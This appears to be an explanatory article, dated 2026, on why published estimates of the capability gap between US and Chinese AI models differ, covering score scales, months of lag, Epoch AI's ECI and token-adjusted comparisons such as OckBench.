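# How token use and the age of tests change estimates of the capability gap between US and Chinese AI models

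## What the gap between US and Chinese models means, and why published figures disagree

The capability gap between American and Chinese AI is the difference in ability between the best AI models that developers in the two countries have released. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Nobody can observe their ability directly, so researchers, government testers and market analysts infer it from test scores. They state the gap as a difference in score or as a length of time. Politicians and investors cite these figures in arguments over chip exports, AI safety rules and what American companies can charge.

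Published figures for the American lead in 2026 ranged from 2.7% to 9%. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, put the lead at 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Its figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, had the lead at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave the lead as "around 3 percent". That figure also came from Bloomberg Intelligence, so the 6% and the 3% are two readings from the same series.

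Other estimates give the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, a news article from July, mentions estimates of six to 12 months. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI also differ on whether China has ever led. Stanford HAI reports that the two countries have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, while on Epoch AI's scale every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

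Published estimates of the gap differ partly because of real disagreement about how good the models are, but a good deal of the difference comes from the units, dates and tests used.

### What the tests compare

The October figure appears to be based on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models on a fixed set of questions, puzzles and other tasks. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), reports scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best model from the American company Anthropic, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. On Arena, users instead bring their own questions and vote on the answers. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cautions that these votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. Stanford HAI's 2.7% and Bloomberg Intelligence's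 3% therefore measure different things, even though the numbers are close.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models available on a given date, worldwide or within one country. In practice, most comparisons of the US and China use only the model from each country that scores highest on the chosen test at the time.

Language models process text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Modern models generate a lot of text before they answer, and the user never reads most of it. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, used 43,000 tokens per task on the company's tests, or about 32,000 words at the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. Developers let customers adjust the amount through a setting called reasoning effort, with labels such as "low", "high", "xhigh" and "max", so one model can have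 several scores on the same test. Token use also changes between versions of a model. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a round-up from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max uses 35% fewer tokens at a high effort setting than the model it replaced.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers typically pay by the token or by subscription, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) explains. The gap between US and Chinese models is different from the gap between closed and open ones, even though most leading American models are closed and many leading Chinese models are open. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba has sold access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights. On the Arena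 scores that Stanford HAI used, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 39 points in March and the best open-weight model by 49.

### Points and months

Arena scores resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. Only the difference between two scores carries information, and under the standard formula it gives the share of votes the stronger model should win:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

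In March the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A 39-point gap means voters should prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Stanford HAI's 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, but that percentage has no clear meaning because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing anything about the votes.

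Percentages of an ordinary test score are more meaningful, since zero means no credit at all, but they still don't measure the gap in time. For example, the best American models might score as follows over half a year on two invented tests, one easy and one hard.

| Month | Best US model, easy test | Best US model, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 20 |
| March | 81 | 35 |
| May | 82 | 50 |
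| July | 83 | 65 |

In July a Chinese developer releases a model that scores 80 on the easy test and 20 on the hard one. It trails the leading American model by 3 points (3.6%) on the easy test, which a newspaper could fairly report as near parity, and by 45 points (69%) on the hard one. On both tests it matches the American model of January, so it is six months behind either way. Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the leader's scores were rising, which the headline percentage doesn't show.

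The same arithmetic works on the real Arena scores. According to Stanford HAI, the leading American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap is equivalent to a little over five months. This rough estimate assumes that the leading score rose steadily and that scores a year apart are comparable. Still, it means that the Arena scores, the most quoted evidence that the gap has closed, imply a gap within a few months of the estimates people usually quote against that claim.

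Epoch AI reports that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The two measures are equally correct, but points are more useful to someone choosing a model today, and months to someone asking how long an advantage lasts.

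### Looking back and looking forward

A gap in months can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leading side reached the trailing side's present ability, as in the invented example. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the trailing side will need to reach the leading side's present ability. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. The Chinese developer in the example would take three months to reach 83 on the easy test if it gained one point a month, but a year if it gained a quarter of a point a month.

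In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, the model that set off the July headlines. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced it on July 16, seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. If Kimi K3 matched those models, the launch dates would put China a few weeks behind. But the blogger's preliminary ECI score, computed from published results, places Kimi K3 between two earlier OpenAI models, which makes the backward-looking lag 4.4 to 5.3 months.

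The forward-looking lag estimates how long Chinese developers will take to match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model launched in April. On Moonshot's own trend line, the company would reach that level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch. On the trend line for Chinese models as a whole, they would reach it in March 2027, eleven months after the launch. About three of those months had already passed by July. Both estimates are extrapolations that depend on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research, which the backward-looking lag does not need. People who say "behind" without explaining usually mean the backward-looking lag.

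The choice of test changed the estimate as much as the choice of lag did. The same backward-looking method gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months when it used scores from Artificial Analysis instead of the ECI. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or work as an agent (multi-step tasks with software tools). Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May, on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The set included almost no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

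### Who leads, and who is measuring

In the US, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the top position, while xAI, Meta and others also build models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this with China, where dozens of companies produce competitive models. The Chinese companies that regularly appear in rankings are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), ByteDance (Doubao and Seed), Tencent (Hy), MiniMax and Xiaomi (MiMo).

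The organizations that measure the gap use different methods and, in some cases, have different interests. Arena collects votes. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an index with weights it sets itself. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to set the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own evaluations, some with unpublished tasks. CAISI belongs to NIST, the US federal standards agency, which describes the center as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Such ties are a reason to look at how each figure was produced, but not to dismiss CAISI's numbers or those of the state-owned China Daily.

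By late 2026 the leading models were as follows. The December scores come from 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

| Ranking | Date (2026) | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | early October | Anthropic's best, 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | 2.3 |
| Arena, general text | 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 |
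| Arena, web-page design | 16–22 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | Qwen4-Max, 1,751 | 73 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 8 December | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax-M4, 47 | 18 |

Each of the four rankings has a different Chinese model in the lead, so which Chinese model is best depends partly on the test. This is less of a problem on the American side, where Anthropic leads three of the four. The differences in the last column use different scales, so 39 in one row does not mean a bigger gap than 18 in another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both new in November, are also among the current American leaders.

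Estimates of the gap also depend on when they were made. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max entered Arena's text ranking in the week to 2 August, only 13 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. An estimate based only on August would have suggested that the gap had nearly closed. By late November it was 39 points again, the same as Stanford HAI had found in March, because Google had released stronger models and Qwen3.8-Max's score had fallen from 1,496 to 1,484. On the Artificial Analysis index, the American lead went from 4 points in January to 18 in December, but the company rebuilt the index in October, so those two figures aren't on the same scale.

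### Two adjustments

Two analysts who agree on the date, the unit, the kind of lag and the test can still disagree about what the scores mean, for two reasons.

Estimates of the gap depend partly on how many tokens each model used, which scores usually leave out. In the June tests by Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51 with 43,000 tokens per task, and MiniMax-M3, also Chinese, scored 44 with 24,000. GLM-5.2 may be the better model, or MiniMax-M3 might have closed some of the distance if it had written as much. We can't tell which from the two scores alone. Adjusting for tokens measures how far apart two models are when both can use the same number.

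The other is how fresh the test is, meaning how little chance a developer has had to see it, train on it or tune a model for it. In the DW article, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared some Chinese developers' methods to those of schools that teach pupils to pass exams without understanding the subject. Neaher meant distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, but the worry applies to any developer, American or Chinese, that could practise on a benchmark's questions. Replacing old public tests with new or unpublished ones measures how far apart the models are on tasks that neither side could prepare for.

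Equal token allowances and fresh tests can each widen or narrow the gap. An equal allowance will tend to widen it if the trailing model needed more tokens to get its score, and narrow it if the leading model did. The effect of fresh tests depends on which side's scores had gained more from preparation, and if both had gained equally, the gap may hardly change.

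## How test scores are converted into months of lag

Epoch AI and the blogger scaling01 both convert test scores into months of lag in four steps. They collect scores, fit a single scale of ability to them, plot the best ability each country had reached by each date, and measure the backward-looking lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines. Depending on the choices made at each step, the estimated lag for Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, ranges from five weeks to six months.

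### Fitting one scale of ability

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so a plain average of the available scores would favour models that took easy tests. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

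The simplest version has one number for each model and one for each task. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper about a shared repository of AI test results, uses this one-parameter model:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Its chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. The difference θ − δ is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Statisticians call an ability inferred this way latent.

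An invented example shows how the formula links different tests. Assume that all the tasks on a test are equally hard, and that model A solves 50% of test X and 20% of test Y. The log-odds of 50% are 0 and those of 20% are −1.39, so Y is 1.39 units harder than X. Model B has only taken test Y, and solves half of it, so B's ability equals Y's difficulty. That puts B 1.39 units above A, and the formula predicts that B would solve 80% of test X. Real results never fit this neatly, so with hundreds of models, software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

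Some evaluators report ability on an Elo-style scale like Arena's, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Suppose a model solves a certain task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points below it has odds that are lower by a factor of 10^(200/400), or 3.16, so it succeeds about 24% of the time. On an easier task, which the better model solves 90% of the time, the weaker one would succeed 74% of the time. The same 200-point difference in ability therefore produces a difference in scores of 26 percentage points on the first task and 16 on the second.

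Epoch AI's ECI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks and gives each benchmark a slope:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a model's ECI increases from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A lead of ten percentage points near the middle of the range therefore corresponds to about five ECI points on WeirdML but only about two on ARC-AGI. The frontier has lately risen by about 14 ECI points a year, so that lead equals a little over four months on WeirdML and less than two on ARC-AGI.

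*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the index. It used 1,324 scores, which covered less than a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The formula does not set a scale, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. The current version gives each model a 90% interval and leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

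The Artificial Analysis index is simpler. It is a weighted average of benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. scaling01 objects that its hand-set weights don't account for how hard each benchmark is or how well each one distinguishes between good models.

### Reading a lag off the scale

Developers release new models weeks or months apart, so each country's frontier rises in steps, and a Chinese model will rarely have exactly the same score as an American one. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to calculate the lag. An analyst can count from the release of the nearest American frontier model above the Chinese one, which gives the shorter lag, or from the nearest one below, which gives the longer lag. The analyst can also fit a smooth trend line to each country's frontier models and measure the time between the lines. The blogger prefers trend lines but reports all three.

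| Lag of Kimi K3, in months | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| From nearest US model above | 1.2 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| From nearest US model below | 1.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Counting from a neighbouring model uses only the order of the models, so stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would not change the lag as long as the order stayed the same. Trend lines also depend on the spacing between scores and the shape of the curve. scaling01 used an S-shaped curve for the Artificial Analysis index, which cannot go above 100. One unusually good or bad release doesn't move a trend line much, but the line can also hide a real change of pace.

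On both indexes, the trend lines give a longer lag than the neighbouring models do, which suggests that Kimi K3 was better than expected from earlier Chinese releases. scaling01 left open whether the model was an outlier, pending later releases. In the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September, the best Chinese model before Kimi K3 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. Three more Chinese models passed that score within four weeks of Kimi K3's launch: Qwen 3.8 Max and new versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. This makes it less likely that Kimi K3 was an outlier, although none of the three reached its score.

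Kimi K3's score had meanwhile risen from the preliminary 155.5 to 157.3. The models with the nearest scores were still GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in February and March, so the lag at launch remained 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. This is shorter than the 6.1 months in the table partly because it uses Kimi K3's own score instead of a Chinese trend line. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of 7.3 and 3.1 months on the same trend line. An estimate of five months for a single model can therefore be wrong by about two months either way, even if the trend line is exactly right and the tests have no flaws.

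### Why the two indexes disagree about Kimi K3

Kimi K3 scores close to Claude Opus 4.8 on both indexes, slightly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index and 0.4 points behind on the September ECI. The indexes differ more on American models released earlier. According to scaling01, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, from June and July, ranked above Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, also scored above Kimi K3, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, scored more than four points above it. The lag is longer on the ECI because OpenAI's spring models do better there.

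The mix of tests is the most likely reason. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 used some agent tests, but also competition mathematics, FrontierMath, chess puzzles and factual questions. Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath. The ECI also treats harder benchmarks as more informative, so weakness on very hard mathematics lowers a model's score more than it would in an average that ignores difficulty.

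A calculation by scaling01 helps separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the units. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI correlate closely across models, so the blogger converted the Artificial Analysis scores to log-odds and fitted a line to predict the ECI from them. The line predicted 158.3 for Kimi K3, but the preliminary result was 155.5. The shortfall of 2.8 points, worth about 2.4 months at the recent pace, can't come from the units because both figures are in ECI points. Some of it was probably noise, since the preliminary result was within the prediction's 80% range of 154.5 to 162.0, and about two-thirds of the shortfall had disappeared by September.

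scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. That seems fair, and it means that someone choosing a coding assistant could reasonably prefer the shorter lag. The difference matters more for forecasts. On the blogger's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, and on the ECI they never do.

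### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI calculates the gap between the US and China for every day since 2023 and takes the average, since a single model shows the lag on only one day. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better. Scores within one ECI point count as equal. In data through late 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

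Under this method, the lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Applied to the September scores, the method gives the following lags for 2026.

| From | Best Chinese model | ECI | First US frontier model more than a point better | Lag in months, first day to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 6.7 to 7.6 |
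| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 to 7.7 |
| 31 March | Qwen 3.6 Plus, then GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | 149.4 to 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.2 to 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 to 5.9 (31 August) |

The lag averaged 6.0 months from January to August 2026, a figure calculated from Epoch AI's scores rather than published by Epoch AI. That is only about a month below the average for 2023 to 2025. Kimi K3 cut the lag from 7.1 months to 4.4 overnight, but the lag had also been 4.4 months at the end of March, and it was back near six by the end of August. Measuring only on days when Chinese models launch therefore makes the lag look shorter than measuring every day.

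The low point in March depends heavily on the one-point tolerance. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.6 points below GPT-5, so if a Chinese model had to match or beat the American score, the lag that day would have been 7.8 months. The tolerance has much less effect on the average over the whole eight months, which rises only to 6.3 months without it.

Epoch AI separately estimates how far open-weight models from any country trail the best models. In October 2025 it found an average gap of three months and about 7 points. Its newer estimate, which covers January to May 2026, is four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

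The 2026 result puts the gap at 8 ECI points and four months, but at the frontier's recent pace 8 points should take 6.9 months. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, when the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, appeared. Most of the difference comes from a rule that Epoch AI applies to the months but not to the points. To allow for uncertainty, it refits the index many times on random resamples of the scores, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those refits. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up with a lower score, as long as the closed model is not significantly better. When the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

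The last month or so of the difference arises because the frontier rises in steps, so its pace in any given period can differ from 14 points a year, which is an average over nearly two years. At that average pace, four months corresponds to 4.7 points, so the 5% rule in effect disregards about three of the 8 points.

Under this rule, noisier scores make the lag look shorter, because an open-weight model can more easily come out ahead in 5% of the refits. Epoch AI's estimates of a four-month lag for open-weight models and a seven-month lag for China use different rules and cover different years, so they don't show that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. Under the stricter rule, the open-weight lag is six months, about the same as the Chinese lag in 2026, as expected given that most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

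Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. A 7-point gap equals 14 months of lag at that pace but six months at the current one, so the lag in months can shrink while the gap in points stays the same. All these estimates date models from their public release, so they can misstate the lag if a developer holds back a finished model.

### How well the assumptions hold

The ECI rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend it as the simplest thing to try. It works fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. In an earlier analysis of much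 the same data, Epoch AI found a second dimension, which it called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A country whose developers concentrate on coding will therefore look closer to the frontier on an index full of coding tests, and Kimi K3's results are consistent with that.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates each model's score using benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. In Epoch AI's example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At the recent pace of progress, that five-point difference corresponds to more than four months. An overall lag is an average across fields, so a model can be almost level in one field and most of a year behind in another.

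Even within a single scale, the slopes affect the result. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. For example, a model that scores 60% on WeirdML and 50% on ARC-AGI has the same average as a model with the two scores reversed. If the tests are equally noisy, the second model's ECI would be about one point higher, equivalent to a little under a month, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. Ho and colleagues mention another weakness, which is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new information.

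IRT also needs many test-takers. Schools have thousands of pupils, but an AI benchmark may have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related and from the same developer. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how this affects the results. They took realistic abilities and question difficulties from six widely used benchmarks, used them to generate artificial test results under 18,000 sets of conditions, and checked how accurately four common estimation tools recovered the original values. The traditional tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

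This criticism applies only partly to the ECI. Jiang and colleagues studied tests with few models and many questions, whereas the ECI has several times more models than benchmarks and is small enough for one of the slower, traditional tools. But its models do cluster, and it has the least data at the top of the scale, where a gap estimate needs the most. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, which separate the leaders, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method therefore overestimates the difficulty of those tests. The intervals for the top scores also overlap. In the September figures, the 90% interval is 153.7 to 159.7 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 156.1 to 161.2 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K3's interval overlaps most of both, so its place between them is a best guess. CAISI also uses IRT, and the same questions about sample size apply to its estimates.

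The third assumption is that the scale stays the same while the tests on it change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a case in which METR, a research organization, revised its set of tasks. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Costa compared the seven models in the audit that had results on both versions. When the task length doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though with only seven models the true factor could be from 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that evaluators would need 23 to 31 models with results on both versions to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

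Stretching a test's scale doesn't change the lag in months if it applies to every model, because the gap and the trend stretch together. The conversion goes wrong when an analyst takes the leader's history from the old version of a test and the trailing model's score from the new one. The ECI avoids this by refitting all models together whenever new results come in, so old scores can change even though the models are the same. In the data behind the seven-month estimate, the best Chinese models of November 2025 were about 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3. In the September 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, was 0.95 points below o3, just inside the tolerance. Under Epoch AI's rule, that revision cuts the lag on the day of Kimi K2 Thinking's release from 6.7 months to 4.9.

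Ho and colleagues note that test scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computing it may use while answering, and that outside sources generally do not hold these constant. The ECI gives each model a single score. In the table behind the open-weight estimate, for example, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.2 at both "low" and "xhigh" reasoning effort. A lag based on the ECI therefore does not show how many tokens either side needed to reach its scores.

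## How the number of tokens a model spends changes its score

A reasoning model usually gets more questions right when it writes more before answering, because it can try another approach or check a calculation. Its performance on a test is therefore a curve of accuracy against tokens used, and a published score is one point on that curve.

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, traced such a curve for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave the model 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science at five effort settings. (The paper dates from 2025, but its current version covers models released up to spring 2026.)

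| GPT-5.5 effort setting | Accuracy, % | Average output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.0 | 260 |
| low | 75.0 | 1,603 |
| medium | 86.0 | 4,692 |
| high | 88.5 | 10,018 |
| xhigh | 90.0 | 13,271 |

Going from low to medium effort took about 3,100 extra tokens per problem and added 11 points. Going from medium to xhigh took another 8,600 tokens and added only 4 points. The second gain was smaller partly because few unsolved problems remained, but the gain per doubling of tokens also shrank on the log-odds scale, from about 0.8 between "none" and "low" to about 0.25 between "medium" and "xhigh".

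The newer GPT-6 Astra follows the same pattern on a broader set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports index scores that rise from 43 at low effort to 57 at max effort. At high effort, the model had already gained 12 of those 14 points while using less than half as many tokens as at max effort.

Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better answer. On the OckBench problems they rarely solved, OpenAI's models often wrote at length and still failed. A model can also score higher without using more tokens. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored significantly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than its predecessor while using roughly as many tokens. Google had raised the score at every level of token use, whereas a customer who chooses a higher effort setting only makes the same model use more tokens.

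### What a comparison at maximum effort hides

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, customers could run it at only one effort setting, "max". In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, the software developer Willison (2026) asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it wrote 13,241 tokens of reasoning before a 3,417-token answer. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot had run all its published benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol use on similar tests.

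On OckBench, the best Chinese result was 82.5%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash at "max", and the best American one was 90.0%, from GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". The scores alone show a 7.5-point gap, but the Chinese model also generated 6.3 times as many tokens.

Lower effort settings can also change the gap. On the version of its index in use in early autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points at max effort and Kimi K3 44, a gap of 9. At each model's "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra dropped 7 points to 46 and Kimi K3 dropped 14 to 30, which widened the gap to 16.

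Models with the same label can still use different numbers of tokens, because each developer decides what "low" means. On the index's next version, Kimi K3 generated about three times as many tokens at "low" as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Equal tokens, equal scores or a penalty

An analyst who has both curves can compare the two models' accuracy at the same token count. The result is a gap in points, like an ordinary score gap, and it suits anyone with a fixed supply of computing. The comparison requires results from both models at similar token counts. Evaluators can get these by changing a model's effort setting or by cutting it off at a token limit, but the two methods may give different results. A model that isn't told about the limit may be cut off partway through its reasoning and score nothing on a problem it could have solved with fewer tokens.

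The opposite approach compares how many tokens each model needs to reach the same score, say 80%, and gives a ratio instead of a gap in points. This only works for scores that both models can reach. It is also imprecise near the top of a curve, where a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in tokens.

Both approaches leave the reader with two quantities to consider, accuracy and tokens. A penalised score combines them into one. The OckScore that Du and colleagues propose is

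OckScore = accuracy − λ · ln(T/C + 1)

Accuracy is in percentage points, T is the average number of output tokens per problem, and ln is the natural logarithm. Du and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 10 and C, a reference length, to 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 83,585 tokens, so its penalty is 10 · ln(9.36), or 22.4 points, and its OckScore is 60.1. GPT-5.4 at medium effort averaged 3,177 tokens, so its penalty is 2.8 points.

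Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of a very long answer lowers the score by about 6.9 points, however many tokens it adds. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens lowers the score by 5.1 points, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by 0.9. Differences in length therefore have little effect on the scores of models whose answers are already short. The formula also counts a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a large, expensive model.

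Choosing λ means judging how much accuracy a token is worth. Du and colleagues got a λ of about 20 when they fitted the formula to the models with the best combinations of accuracy and length. They also listed 22 rankings they expected within model families, such as a newer version beating an older one, and a λ between 2 and 6 fitted these best. They chose 10, which lies between the two results, and do not claim that it is the right trade-off for any particular user.

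The ranking of models stays similar when λ is anywhere from 5 to 15, but the gaps between their scores change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is half a point ahead of GPT-5.4 in accuracy but 19 points behind in OckScore. It would be 9 points behind with a λ of 5 and 39 behind with a λ of 20. OckScore can therefore help rank models, but the point gap between an American and a Chinese model depends mostly on the choice of λ.

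### The token gap on OckBench

Du and colleagues built OckBench to highlight differences in how many tokens models use. They started with existing benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran a varied group of models on the problems and kept those that between 10% and 90% of the models solved. They then picked the 100 mathematics, 60 coding and 40 science problems on which token use varied most. Each model got one attempt per problem, and the token count included the reasoning as well as the answer.

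| Model and setting | Country | Accuracy, % | Tokens per problem | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | US | 86.0 | 4,692 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | US | 82.0 | 3,177 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 83.0 | 7,481 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (low) | US | 75.0 | 1,603 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 76.0 | 3,263 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 84.5 | 28,582 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (max) | China | 82.5 | 83,585 | 60.1 |
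| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (max) | China | 80.0 | 72,626 | 58.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 75.0 | 42,243 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 67.5 | 26,178 | 54.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, and their accuracy differed by half a point, or one problem out of 200. Kimi K2.6 used 12.9 times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored a point lower. It also used 26 times as many as GPT-5.5 at low effort, with the same accuracy.

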